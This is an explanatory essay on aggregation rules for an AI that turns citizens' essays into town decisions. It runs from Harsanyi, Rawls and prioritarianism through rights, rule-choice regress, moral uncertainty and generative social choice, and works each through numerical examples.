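The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* uses Harsanyi's theorem to argue that a benevolent AI's utility function should not include a term for equality, because the intuition behind such a term is less trustworthy than the theorem's axioms. But Sen had already identified a gap in this argument. The utilities in the theorem represent how people should weigh risks, and they need not be proportional to well-being. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of her well-being. Two people with a well-being of 5 then have a total utility of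 about 4.5, while one person at 10 and another at 0 have a total of about 3.2. The AI would still add utilities, but these already favour the worse off, so the theorem leaves ε open.

Harsanyi's theorem connects how we should treat risks to one person's well-being with how we should weigh the well-being of different people. On his assumptions, anyone who thinks a guaranteed well-being of 5 is no better for a person than a coin toss between 10 and 0 must judge outcomes by total well-being, while anyone who thinks the guaranteed 5 is better for her must give extra weight to people who have less. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede that neutrality about risk looks implausible at first, since it would make an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing it all as good as keeping what one has. They tentatively defend it by arguing that the theorem and impartiality together require one correct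 attitude to risk for everybody, and that neutrality stands out among the candidates for its symmetry. An AI could look for citizens' attitudes to risk in their essays, but it would presumably find many different ones.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) offer another answer to Sen. If the utilitarian ranking of risk-free outcomes can be extended to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions, then the sum used to evaluate outcomes in his theorem is a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. This helps only those who accept that such an extension exists.

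It isn't obvious what "twice as much well-being" means. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk compare it to calling one box twice the size of another, which could refer to its sides, its faces or its volume. Health economists sometimes ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health. Others ask how many people one would have to help a little to match helping one person a lot. The second question assumes that benefits to different people add up, so an AI that used it to measure utilities would already have settled part of the ethical question.

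Rawls's more fundamental objection, as Weithman summarises it in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, is that utilitarianism unjustifiably blurs the distinction between persons. A patient accepts an hour of pain at the dentist because she will enjoy the years of comfort that follow. Under X, one citizen bears the whole loss and 99 others enjoy the gain, so nobody experiences both. In an extreme case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, fallen equipment in a television station has pinned a worker, who is in severe pain, and rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match. With enough viewers, their small pleasures would add up to more than his pain. Utilitarianism would then justify leaving him there until the match ends, which most people think is wrong.

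Utilitarians can reply that communities accept such trades all the time. Towns allow cars on the roads, knowing that someone will probably die, because everyone gains from being able to drive. If nobody knew who would end up at 0 under X, each citizen would face a 1 percent risk of 0 and a 99 percent chance of 10, and many would prefer that to a certain 5. This defence is weaker for an aggregator that reads everyone's essays, because the essays may reveal who the loser will be, in which case she did not face the same risk as everybody else.

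The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a modified sum that gives people more weight the lower they rank, and says it escapes Rawls's charge. Weithman argues that her defence relies on untenable assumptions. Her weighting may also do little for a very small minority. One simple rule of this kind scores a plan by the average utility of the worse-off of two citizens drawn at random. X then scores about 9.8, Y about 5.4 and Z 5, so X still wins and the citizen at 0 still loses.

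### The worst off first

Rawls's own proposal, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), starts from a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or beliefs. He argued that they would choose the difference principle, which permits inequalities in income and wealth only if they benefit the worst off. Applying this principle directly to the utilities in the town means choosing Z.

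Harsanyi had used a similar thought experiment in which each chooser had an equal chance of being anyone. A rational chooser would then compare expected utilities, 9.9 for X, 6.4 for Y and 5 for Z, and pick X. Rawls did not allow his choosers to assign such probabilities, so they would choose the principle whose worst possible outcome was least bad, a rule known as maximin.

Harsanyi replied in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) that this leads to absurd decisions. Someone who followed maximin could never cross a street, since a car might hit her. Rawls limited the rule to special conditions, but these are demanding. One of them, quoted in Econlib's critique of his argument, *Egalitarianism as Prudence*, is that the chooser "cares very little, if anything, for what he might gain above the minimum". To meet this condition, a citizen comparing X with Z would have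 to care very little about the difference between 5 and 10.

A weak argument for a principle doesn't make the principle wrong, and *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* separates the difference principle, which concerns justice, from maximin, which concerns choice under uncertainty. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, instead defends the difference principle by appealing to a form of reciprocity that considers whether particular people are better or worse off than they could have been. In the town, the citizen at 0 under X could have had 5. Each of the others would lose 5 if the town chose Z, but would still have 5. Her complaint seems stronger than any one of theirs, and on this approach it doesn't matter that they have 99 complaints.

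*The Harsanyi-Rawls debate*, a forum essay, points out that the rule is also easier to apply than a sum of everyone's happiness. An AI that reads a million essays would probably find it easier to identify the people in desperate trouble than to measure precisely how much everyone else would enjoy a new park.

The rule can impose large losses on many people for a tiny gain to the worst off. Suppose plan W gives 99 people 10 and one person 4.9. The minimum is still higher under Z, so the rule selects Z, and 99 people each lose 5 points so that one can gain 0.1. The result would be the same if a million people were at 10. In 1974, Rawls replied to objections of this kind that he did not mean the criterion for small-scale decisions, such as how a doctor should treat patients. He meant it for the basic institutions of a society, where he expected the prospects of different groups to rise together,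 and he measured those prospects in resources such as income instead of happiness. His reply is reasonable for a constitution, but it gives a council no reason to let an AI apply the rule to routine decisions such as bus timetables.

### Priority without equality

Parfit describes a less extreme rule, the Priority View, on which "benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are". A large enough gain to people who are better off can still outweigh a small gain to the worst off, so supporters of the view, called prioritarians, can prefer W to Z. Applied to utilities, Atkinson's formula with any ε above 0 is one way to express the view.

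Parfit distinguishes this from the familiar point that a dollar usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one. That is a fact about money, which utilitarians also accept. Prioritarians add that when two people would gain the same amount of well-being, the gain matters more if it goes to the one with less. It matters more because that person's well-being is low, not because it is lower than someone else's. Parfit compares this to people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

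He separates the two ideas by imagining a world whose two halves have never heard of each other. He compares a case where one half is at 100 and the other at 200 with a case where everyone is at 140. Someone might prefer the second case, although its average is lower. Inequality can't have its usual bad effects here, because neither half can envy or dominate the other. A person who finds it odd to object to inequality between people who don't know about each other can still say that gains to people at 100 matter more.

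Parfit admits that his view doesn't specify how much more weight to give benefits to worse-off people. That is left to judgement, which somebody has to turn into a number for an AI. Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, adds that the view can favour small benefits to people who are already well off over much larger benefits to people who are even better off. For example, someone with one luxury home would have priority over someone with two. How much this matters depends on the weights. With ε = 1, a small gain to a person at 80 counts only 1.125 times as much as one to a person at 90, and even with ε = 5 it counts 1.8 times as much. Crisp's alternative is to give special priority only to people who lack enough, which removes the problem among the rich but requires a definition of enough.

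The AI would also have to know whether to measure how badly off people are at a given moment or over their whole lives. Parfit compares a programme that slightly relieves a painful illness among rich people with one that pays for seaside holidays for the poor. The rich patients are worse off during an attack but better off over their lives. If whole lives count, the holidays could come first. An essay mostly describes how its author is doing now, so an aggregator that relied on it might favour a rich person who wrote during a bad week over a poor person who wrote during a good one.

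### Equality for its own sake

A prioritarian would not object to inequality that was bad for nobody. Some egalitarians think it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Parfit's main objection to them is that they must see something good in "levelling down", reducing the better off to the level of the worse off without benefiting anyone.

In the town, levelling down would turn Y into a plan that gives everyone 4. Sixty people would lose half their well-being and the other 40 would gain nothing. No version of Atkinson's formula could rank this plan above Y, because W always falls when someone loses and nobody gains. A formula with a separate term for equality could rank it above Y. Suppose the AI takes average utility and subtracts λ times the average difference between two citizens, where λ is another number that someone has to set. Y has an average of 6.4 and an average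 difference of about 1.94, so the AI will rank giving everyone 4 above Y if λ is above about 1.24.

Egalitarians can avoid that decision by choosing a smaller λ, and nearly all of them value other things besides equality. Parfit (2012) considers this answer insufficient, because a moral theory can reach the right overall verdict and still be wrong about which facts count in favour of an outcome. If everyone's getting 4 is in no way better than Y, then a theory that implies it is better in one way is mistaken, even if the theory ranks Y higher overall.

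The philosopher Larry Temkin accepts that levelling down has something in its favour. His paper *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* traces the force of the objection to an assumption he calls the Slogan, which says that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone in some respect. He challenges this assumption with a case about saints and sinners in the afterlife. Many people think it would be unjust for the worst murderers to fare better than the saints, even if no saint would gain from a change and the outcome is worse for nobody. If justice can matter in this way, equality might too.

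Temkin thinks it is unfair when some people are blind through no fault of their own and others are not. He therefore thinks a world where everyone is blind would be better in that one respect, though he would not blind anybody to bring it about. He also credits the philosopher Ingmar Persson with an argument that prioritarians, too, evaluate outcomes by something other than how much people gain. They believe a benefit to a worse-off person improves the world more than an equal benefit to someone better off, although the worse-off person gains no more from it.

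This defence shows that the levelling-down objection doesn't refute the egalitarian view, but it gives little reason to accept that view. Readers who do not share Temkin's sense that natural bad luck is unfair will probably not be persuaded. For a practical aggregator, the Priority View has the advantage that no setting of its parameter could lead the AI to make some people worse off without benefiting anyone.

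### What should be equal

So far, the AI has compared people's final levels of well-being. But a council usually distributes resources such as money, land or hours of care, and some people benefit more than others from the same amount. Suppose a council has 100 hours of care to divide between A, who gains one point of happiness from each hour, and B, who needs three hours to gain one point.

| Aim | Hours for A | Hours for B | A's happiness | B's happiness | Total |
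|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Equal shares | 50 | 50 | 50 | 16.7 | 66.7 |
| Equal happiness | 25 | 75 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Atkinson's parameter again covers the whole range. With ε = 0.5, A gets 75 hours. With ε = 1, which amounts to multiplying people's happiness, each person gets 50. An AI using that rule would therefore divide the hours equally, even though nobody had told it to value equal shares. With ε = 2, A gets about 37 hours, and as ε increases further, A's share falls towards 25.

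Whether any of these divisions is fair depends on why B needs three times as much. He may be disabled and need help to wash and dress. Sen pointed out in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* that maximising total happiness would then give him less than others because of his disability. Equal shares would give him more, but he would still be only a third as happy as A.

B may instead have expensive tastes. In 1981, Dworkin imagined someone who cannot be content without plovers' eggs and vintage claret. Making everyone equally happy would require people with modest tastes to pay for these. Dworkin concluded that justice requires equal resources. He described shipwrecked people who each receive the same number of clamshells and use them to bid for everything on their island, until nobody would rather have someone else's bundle. They could also buy insurance against disability before they knew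 who would need it. Wharton allocates courses on a similar principle, giving students nearly equal budgets of points, though without the insurance.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that people don't choose many of their tastes, and that it can be as much bad luck to need claret as to need a wheelchair. Parfit attributes a related difficulty to the philosopher Robert Nozick. If natural inequality is bad in itself, it is hard to explain why only unequal resources should matter, and not also, for example, the difference between the sighted and the blind.

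A's happiness can mislead as well, because her desires may have shrunk to fit her deprivation, as Sen warned. Philosophers call such desires adaptive preferences, and a council that equalized happiness would penalize her for them by giving her a quarter of the help. If the council compares capabilities instead, B receives more for a disability but not for an acquired taste for claret, and A's contentment doesn't reduce her share. Sen left the choice of which capabilities count largely to public discussion, while the philosopher Martha Nussbaum proposed a list of ten.

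Equal happiness also differs from equality in the outcomes that officials can observe. If a town put every home within 400 metres of a bus stop, a keen cyclist would gain nothing, while a neighbour with bad knees would gain a great deal. To make the two equally happy, the town would have to treat them differently. Equal outcomes are easier to check than equal happiness, but a town can equalise only some of those outcomes at once.

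The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik raised a related problem in the conversation at Edge where Wolfram described the essays. She noted that formal results show that no single system for granting mortgages can achieve every kind of fairness people care about, such as fairness between groups and between individuals. Even a bank that knew exactly who would repay would face this conflict. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one district would repay a loan, and 50 of 100 in another. If the bank lends to all of those people and no one else, it approves 80 percent of one district and 50 percent of the other. If it approves 65 percent of each, it must turn away 15 people who would have repaid and lend to 15 who wouldn't.

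### Rights as limits on the rule

A rule based only on utilities doesn't account for how a plan produces them. The citizen at 0 under X might have an illness that the town can't afford to treat, or the town might have jailed her without trial to calm her neighbours. The utilities would be the same in both cases, but most people would see a great difference between them.

Rawls handled such matters with a principle that comes before the difference principle. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains, his first principle guarantees everyone equal basic rights and liberties, and a second principle then deals with opportunities and economic inequality. An aggregator could follow the same order by rejecting every plan that violates a listed right before it compares the utilities of the rest. The hospital worker's essay on the town budget already includes a similar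 rule, which rejects any budget that closes the women's shelter. A right would go further, because it would apply whatever the other citizens wanted.

Such limits seem most necessary when maximising the sum, since that rule would permit torturing an innocent person if enough others each gained a tiny amount. But rules that favour the worse off can also require large sacrifices. Parfit imagines that every birth produces twins, one sighted and one blind, and that surgeons always transplant one eye from the sighted baby to the other. He is inclined to think this would be justified, while others would say people have a right to the organs they are born with.

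Absolute rights can also lead to terrible results. Temkin asks whether it would be wrong to imprison an innocent man for five minutes to save a million lives. The length of the list of rights matters too. Nozick held that most goods already belong to particular people and are not available for anyone to distribute. If the AI had to respect property rights as strong as those he defended, it would have to reject any budget that relied on taxes to help the poor, and citizens' essays could influence little. Parfit replies that such claims may have force within existing institutions but can't settle which institutions people should have.

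Rights can even conflict with a unanimous preference. In 1970, Sen gave the example of a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, which a prudish man, a lewd man or nobody might read. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, then himself, then nobody. If each man has the right to decide whether he reads the book, then nobody reading it is better than the prude reading it, and the lewd man reading it is better than nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so the judgements form a cycle in which every outcome is worse than another. The conflict arises because each man cares about what the other reads. Computational essays would give people plenty of room to express preferences like that, so an AI that protects private choices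 would sometimes have to reject an outcome that everyone says they prefer to the one it chooses.

### What people choose when asked

Philosophers haven't agreed on a rule, so researchers have asked ordinary people which one they would choose. In a series of experiments from the 1980s, the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of five students discuss principles for distributing income before any of them knew which income they would receive. The options included maximising the lowest income, maximising the average, and maximising the average while guaranteeing a minimum. Each group's choice had to be unanimous, and it affected what the members earned.

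About three quarters of the groups chose to maximize average income with a guaranteed minimum. Almost none chose to raise the lowest income as far as possible. The result fits neither Rawls's view nor Harsanyi's well, since the students wanted protection from very low incomes but would accept only a limited reduction in average income to get it.

In the town, however, their favourite rule doesn't determine a plan until someone sets the floor. It gives plan X with no floor, Y with a floor of 4, and Z with a floor of 5. The groups in the experiments also had to settle on a floor, and they did not all choose the same one.

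Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the veil of ignorance to AI in 2023. Their five studies, with about 2,500 participants, used a game in which members of a group gathered wood from fields of unequal quality with help from an AI assistant. Participants chose whether the assistant should maximise the group's total harvest or help the worst-off member. Those who didn't know which field they would get chose to help the worst off more often, and gave fairness as their reason more often, than those who knew. Neither attitudes to risk nor politics adequately explained the choice.

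A veil doesn't always push people in that direction. In 2019, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman asked participants to imagine an equal chance of being each person affected by a dilemma, such as whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save several pedestrians. This made them more willing to save the greater number. The question included Harsanyi's equal probabilities, whereas Weidinger's participants chose between policies for people with unequal starting positions. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that whether to allow such probabilities is itself a moral question, because the two designs express different ideals. By choosing a design, the experimenter therefore takes a position on part of what the experiment might seem to test.

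Other experiments suggest that people care how an inequality came about. In 2020, Ingvild Almås, Alexander Cappelen and Bertil Tungodden reported on an experiment in which Americans and Norwegians decided whether to redistribute earnings between two workers. Americans accepted more inequality than Norwegians in the same situation, but participants in both countries accepted much more when one worker had been more productive than when luck had determined the earnings. The cost of redistribution made little difference. None of the rules for plans X, Y and Z could reproduce the distinction between productivity and luck, because they don't depend on whether anyone earned her position.

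Designers of an aggregator can learn from such findings which rules people are likely to accept, and which would provoke resistance in a given country. The findings can't show that a popular rule is right, since a majority may be content with a rule that treats a minority badly. Most of these experiments also used money or points in a game instead of well-being. A participant who wants a guaranteed minimum income may give priority to the worse off, or may believe that the first few thousand dollars do the most good. Only the first reason would count against X in the town, because the utilities already include whatever good the money does.

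## Who chooses the rule the AI applies

If the rule decides between plans X, Y and Z, whoever chooses the rule has more influence over the town than any of its 100 citizens. Adding up the citizens' utilities gives X, which leaves one citizen with nothing. Multiplying them gives Y, and looking only at the worst off gives Z, where everyone is equal. Citizens could choose the rule in their essays, a constitution could fix it in advance, or the AI could weigh several moral theories. If nobody chooses, the AI will still apply some rule from its training.

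### Asking the citizens

Each citizen could add a line to her essay saying how the AI should make trade-offs. In the simplest version, she writes a value for ε, the inequality aversion in Atkinson's formula. The AI chooses X if ε is below about 0.98, Y if it is between about 0.98 and 4.58, and Z if it is higher. For example, 45 citizens might write 0, 30 might write 1 and 25 might write 20.

| How the AI combines the 100 values | Resulting ε | Plan |
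|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 0 | X |
| Median | 1 | Y |
| Mean | 5.3 | Z |

The citizens have stated their principles exactly, but the AI still needs a rule for combining them. It could ask people which of the three methods they prefer, but it would then need a method for combining those answers. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock raised this problem in a 1962 book about constitutions, asking "How is the rule itself chosen?" *Choosing How to Choose* (Barbera and Jackson, 2000) points out that Buchanan and Tullock then sidestepped the question and concentrated on unanimous consent.

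The regress is harmless when every plausible method gives the same answer. If 80 citizens had written 1 and the rest had written numbers between 1 and 4, all three methods would have led to Y, and nobody would have needed to choose among them.

### Rules that choose themselves

One way to stop the regress would be to find a rule that selects itself when people use it to choose among rules. Koray and Slinko (2006), in *Self-Selective Social Choice Functions*, regard a rule that fails this test as inconsistent, since it rejects itself by its own standard. They assume that people rank rules only by the results they expect from them. In one of their examples, retold here with budgets, 19 people rank four options:

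| People | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | C | B | D |
| 4 | B | A | C | D |
| 5 | C | A | B | D |
| 6 | D | B | A | C |

The Borda count picks A. Budget B beats each of the others in one-on-one majority votes, so any rule that selects such an option picks B. A runoff between the two budgets with the most first places picks C, and counting first places picks D. Now the same people vote on which of the four rules to use, and each person ranks the rules in the same order as the budgets they pick. The second set of rankings matches the first, so each rule picks itself and the test doesn't separate them.

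In other cases a familiar rule does not select itself. Koray and Slinko give an example in which two people rank five options A, B, C, D, E and a third ranks them E, B, C, D, A. The Borda count picks B, with 9 points to A's 8. Suppose the only other rule available is to let the first person decide, which gives A. Two of the three people prefer A to B, so using the Borda count to choose between the two rules makes the first person dictator.

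Koray (2000), in *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems*, proved that a rule that treats all options alike and follows unanimous preferences selects itself in every case only if it is a dictatorship.

Koray and Slinko consider this test too strict, because a rule has to pass it even against rivals that no society would consider using. They show that some non-dictatorial rules pass if a constitution first excludes certain rivals, such as every rule that can pick an option when everyone prefers a particular alternative. Someone would still have to decide what the constitution excludes. This example of an exclusion also doesn't help the Borda count in the case with three people, because an option that is someone's favourite can't be one that everyone ranks below another.

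### Rules that people would leave in place

Barbera and Jackson set a weaker requirement. They call a voting rule self-stable if no alternative has enough support to replace it under that rule. If a change needs s votes, fewer than s people must prefer any given alternative threshold.

An invented case shows how majority rule can fail even this test. Suppose 60 of 100 citizens are cautious and each expect to support one proposed change in ten, while the other 40 are eager and each expect to support nine in ten, all independently of one another. Each citizen wants only for votes to go her way. A change that barely reaches 51 votes will typically have about 38 eager supporters and 13 cautious ones, so it passes against the wishes of most cautious citizens. All 60 of them would do better on average with a higher threshold, and under majority rule they have the votes to raise it.

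If changing the threshold takes 67 votes, the 60 cautious citizens can't change it, and majority rule survives. If there were 70 of them, they would have enough votes to replace it. Barbera and Jackson prove that every society has at least one self-stable pair of rules, one for ordinary decisions and one for changing that rule. But the common pair, a simple majority for decisions and two thirds for changing the rule, is not self-stable in some societies.

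They also give a real example of an unstable arrangement. In California, school bond measures needed a two-thirds majority, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4 percent of voters supported lowering it to 55 percent, which was enough to change the rule but too few to pass a bond under either threshold.

A town could adopt the same structure by letting a majority of essays set ε and requiring a larger majority to change it. This would prevent constant revision, but it would also protect whichever value came first, even an unfair one. Barbera and Jackson say they aim to explain which constitutions last and don't claim that those are better. They also mention that one could add a rule for changing the amendment rule, and so on.

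Somebody also has to set the size of the larger majority. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study how to decide which options a society should accept at all. They leave the level of support open because some settings might require 90 percent and others only 40. They also give minorities a veto in proportion to their size. A group that makes up a share s of the population can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and every member prefers the same options to it, provided these make up more than a share 1 − s of all the options. With only plans X, Y and Z on the list, it would take at least 34 of the 100 citizens to block one. The citizen who ends up at 0 under X could not block it alone, although she most needs a veto.

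People might find it easier to agree on a rule behind a veil of ignorance. But Rawls and Harsanyi designed different veils and reached different rules, so somebody has to choose the veil. Barbera and Jackson add that such an agreement could only be a starting point, because once people learn where they stand, they will keep the rule only if it is self-stable. Citizens who write essays already know a good deal about where they stand. A town could imitate a veil by choosing ε now for decisions that begin in twenty years, which would weaken self-interest but not remove disagreements of principle.

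### A constitution, or several

In Wolfram's 2018 version, the AI constitution supplies the rule and the citizens' programs supply the preferences. This stops the regress at a document that people wrote earlier. Countries have done much the same. The US Constitution was to take effect once nine states had ratified it, although the Articles of Confederation required all thirteen to agree to any amendment. No earlier rule authorised this change, yet Americans came to accept the new constitution. A constitution can therefore work despite the regress, but its authority has to come from something besides a prior rule.

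Wolfram doubts that everyone could agree on one constitution. In 2016 he called it "obviously hopeless" to combine all the world's ethical systems, and he suggested that constitutions might instead belong to clusters of people with similar personalities and motivations, wherever they live. People could also fork a constitution, as programmers fork a program by copying it and changing the copy.

This would settle some disagreements. The group of 45 citizens who want ε = 0 and the group of 25 who want ε = 20 could each have an AI that follows their own principles, as long as the two groups share nothing. But suppose they live in two districts that draw on one reservoir during a drought. Under one constitution, water goes where it does the most good in total, and under the other, it goes to the worst-off households. Those rules can be used to divide each district's share, but they don't determine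 how large each share is. Wolfram concedes that the problem of collective decisions returns whenever constitutions have to interact.

The problem of choosing a rule also arises within a single constitution. Because some of its terms will be fuzzy, Wolfram imagines the AI applying several "renderings" of the text together and using some mechanism to pick the overall conclusion. That mechanism would be another aggregation rule. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about the written principles that developers already use to train language models. Somebody has to combine different people's principles into one document, and somebody has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

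A constitution also needs a procedure for change. In 2016, Wolfram considered a clause requiring people to replace 1 percent of the code every year, but then someone has to decide which 1 percent. He concluded that some part of any such procedure has to be defined once and for all. In a 2023 essay, he added a reason why people should control the procedure. When a law produces an absurd result, courts and legislatures fix the law. An AI that runs everything according to its constitution cannot recognise such a result as a bug, because it has followed its rules correctly.

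Today's AI constitutions are more modest in scope. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, uses the term for documents in which AI companies set out the values and character their models should have, such as Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* and OpenAI's Model Spec. The companies' employees write most of the text, with some outside consultation. These documents describe a model's general conduct and don't set a value of ε for a town. But a town that used one of these models as its aggregator would also adopt the company's choices, unless it explicitly fixed its own rule.

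### Weighing several moral theories

Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty ask how to act when one doesn't know which moral theory is true. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss the leading answer in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). One gives each theory a credence, the probability that it is correct, then evaluates an option by multiplying each theory's score for it by that theory's credence and adding up the results.

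Suppose the AI gives credence c to a theory that favours total well-being and 1 − c to one that considers only the worst-off person. Then

score of a plan = c × (first theory's score) + (1 − c) × (second theory's score)

The second theory scores plans X, Y and Z at 0, 4 and 5. The first could use either the total (990, 640, 500) or the average (9.9, 6.4, 5). With a fixed number of citizens, these always rank plans the same way, so someone who holds the first theory has no reason to prefer one scale to the other. The choice still changes the result:

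| Scale of the first theory | AI chooses Z | AI chooses Y | AI chooses X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | c below 0.7% | c from 0.7% to 1.1% | c above 1.1% |
| Average | c below 42% | c from 42% to 53% | c above 53% |

This is the same difficulty that arose with Ann, Ben and Cy, but with theories instead of people. The AI could rescale every theory's scores to run from 0 to 1, but then adding a plan with no chance of winning could change the winner, as it did in their case.

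The method is attractive because it allows compromise. Plan Y can win even though it is neither theory's first choice, which could not happen if the AI followed the more probable theory. But someone must still supply the credences. If a panel of philosophers supplies them, the town is following the panel. If the AI uses the share of citizens who believe each theory, it is holding a weighted vote, and the regress returns.

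Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have instead proposed a "moral parliament", in which each theory gets imaginary delegates in proportion to a person's credence in it, and the delegates bargain and vote. The parliament also needs a voting rule, and a person may be as unsure which of these methods is right as she is about the theories themselves.

### When nobody chooses

An AI told only to work out "the best thing to do" will still return X, Y or Z. Its operators may never learn what rule led to the answer, or whether it would use the same rule tomorrow. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hadi Hosseini and Samarth Khanna, 2025) tested several language models on dividing goods between people. The models' divisions often differed from those people prefer, and the models failed to use money to even out unequal shares. Some behaved very differently when they chose from a menu of divisions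 instead of producing one. Those models are now old and newer ones may do better, but the effect of the menu shows that a seemingly neutral detail of the request can change how an AI divides things.

Halpern and colleagues identify training on human feedback as one source of such hidden rules. Developers merge people's comparisons of answers into a single score, which under ideal conditions follows the Borda count. This method treats disagreement as noise around a shared truth, even when people want different things. Many developers first replace each divided judgement with the majority's answer. The score then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests an option wins.

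That step, which looks like tidying the data, would change the budget choice from A to B in Koray and Slinko's example. A wins the Borda count but only two of its three head-to-head contests, while B wins all three.

The number of similar answers in the training data can also matter. Suppose someone adds a clumsy paraphrase of B, and all 19 people rank it directly behind B. B's Borda score rises from 33 to 52 and A's from 36 to 45, so B now wins the Borda count too.

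Later training can magnify small differences of this kind. In the idealised case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the trained model gives answer y with a probability proportional to

(its probability before this training) × exp(β × score of y)

where β sets how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Take two answers that were equally likely at first and whose scores differ by 0.1. With β = 1, the model gives the better one 52 percent of the time, and with β = 30, 95 percent.

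A rule like the Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers over those that some people love and others hate. That may suit a town budget, but the developers who trained the model were not choosing a rule for that purpose.

Asking the model to be fair leaves the choice with the model rather than the citizens. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, warn that such a broad instruction gives the model a new form of control over the agenda. The model interprets "fair", makes the trade-offs and selects which parts of people's opinions to emphasise, and nobody can see how. Voting on its drafts afterwards doesn't fully solve this, because people can vote only on what the model wrote.

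Their method builds a stated rule into the writing itself. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Blair and Larson represent each citizen by her own model, for instance one prompted with her written opinion. At every step, this model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Citizen i's utility from a finished statement is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

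U<sub>i</sub> = β Σ log π<sub>i</sub>(next token, given the text so far)

Here β is only a scaling factor. A statement's utility for a citizen measures how likely her model would have been to write it, which stands in for how well it fits her opinion. A search then looks ahead through possible continuations for the statement with the highest utility for the least satisfied citizen. Suppose Ann's model gives one statement a probability of 0.20 and Ben's gives it 0.01, while another statement gets 0.06 and 0.05. The search prefers the second statement because its lower probability is 0.05, compared with 0.01 for the first. In Blair and Larson's experiments, the search produced statements that suited the least satisfied participant better than those from several other methods.

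A second version picks a statement by lottery, with the odds set to maximise the product of everyone's expected utilities, this time using the probabilities themselves as utilities. If 60 citizens accept only statement A and 40 accept only statement B, A gets a 60 percent chance and B gets 40 percent. No group could then do better by taking its proportional share of the probability and assigning it to statements of its choice. If the AI always picked A, the 40 could do better this way, because their share would give B a 40 percent chance.

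Anyone can read and dispute this method's rule, which is an improvement over a vague instruction. But the method doesn't remove the model's influence. A general language model may still propose the tokens that the search considers, so a statement it never proposes cannot win. Each extra token also adds a negative or zero amount to everyone's utility, so this formula by itself favours short statements. And the probability that Ann's model would write a sentence is a poor measure of how much adopting that sentence would improve her life.

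### Whose views count, and in what form

The rule is only one of the value judgements designers have to make. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, separates three decisions: standing is whose views the AI includes, measurement is how it identifies those views, and aggregation is how it combines them. Baum argues that designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because it needs answers before it can find out what society wants.

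Deciding how to measure people's views partly means choosing between the views they hold now and improved versions of them. If the AI corrects the hospital worker's estimate of how many burglaries youth work prevents, it may choose a budget that she would oppose today but support if she knew more. In a 2023 essay, Wolfram similarly asks whether AIs should follow what people do or what they aspire to do, and answers that aspirations differ between people and cultures.

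Standing is harder to settle by consulting people, since someone must first decide whom to consult. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want everyone affected by an AI system to have a say in its development. They recognise that different groups may deserve different weights. They propose that a deliberative council with expert advisers could set these weights democratically, but someone would still have to decide who sits on the council.

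Many of those affected by a decision can't write an essay. A three-year-old has no view on a town budget, but the AI could still count her well-being. If parents write on their children's behalf, the town has to decide whether a couple with four children gets six essays. Teenagers can write their own, but the usual voting age would exclude them, even though they will live with the results longer than most adults.

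Future people can't be consulted, and they may outnumber the living. Suppose a flood wall takes one point of well-being from each of the town's 100 citizens and gives three points each to 200 people who will live there in fifty years. An AI that adds up only the citizens' well-being gets −100 and rejects the wall. If it counts future residents equally, it gets +500. If it discounts future well-being by 3 percent a year, their gain shrinks from 600 to about 137, and the wall is still worth building. At 4 percent, the gain is only about 84, and the AI rejects the wall. The discount rate matters as much here as ε did for the three plans.

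If animals counted only through the essays of people who care about them, a pig's suffering would count only as much as those people's wishes, and an AI that removed external preferences, as Dworkin recommended, would delete those wishes. Counting animals' well-being directly can change how the aggregation rule ranks the options. Suppose a farm near the town keeps hens at a well-being of 1 whatever the council does. The lowest level is then 0 under X and 1 under both Y and Z, so an AI that considers only the worst off no longer has a reason to choose Z over Y.

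## Systems that already turn written opinions into a collective text

Several research groups and governments have built or used systems that turn people's written opinions into a collective text. These systems are useful evidence on how an AI could get from the essays to a result, a step Wolfram doesn't describe.

*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) points out that even a plain summary selects some views and lumps similar ones together, so a language model that condenses many opinions into one text acts as an aggregation rule. Designers can leave that rule implicit in the model or state it explicitly.

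### A list of statements that represents everyone

Sara Fish and colleagues stated their rule in *Generative Social Choice*, which they first posted in 2023. Their system takes free-text opinions on one topic and returns a slate, a short list of statements that each represent about the same number of people. The options are all the statements anyone could write, so the system explores them through two kinds of request to a language model, which the researchers call queries:

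- A discriminative query gives the model one person's answers and a statement. The model predicts how highly she would rate the statement as an expression of her view.
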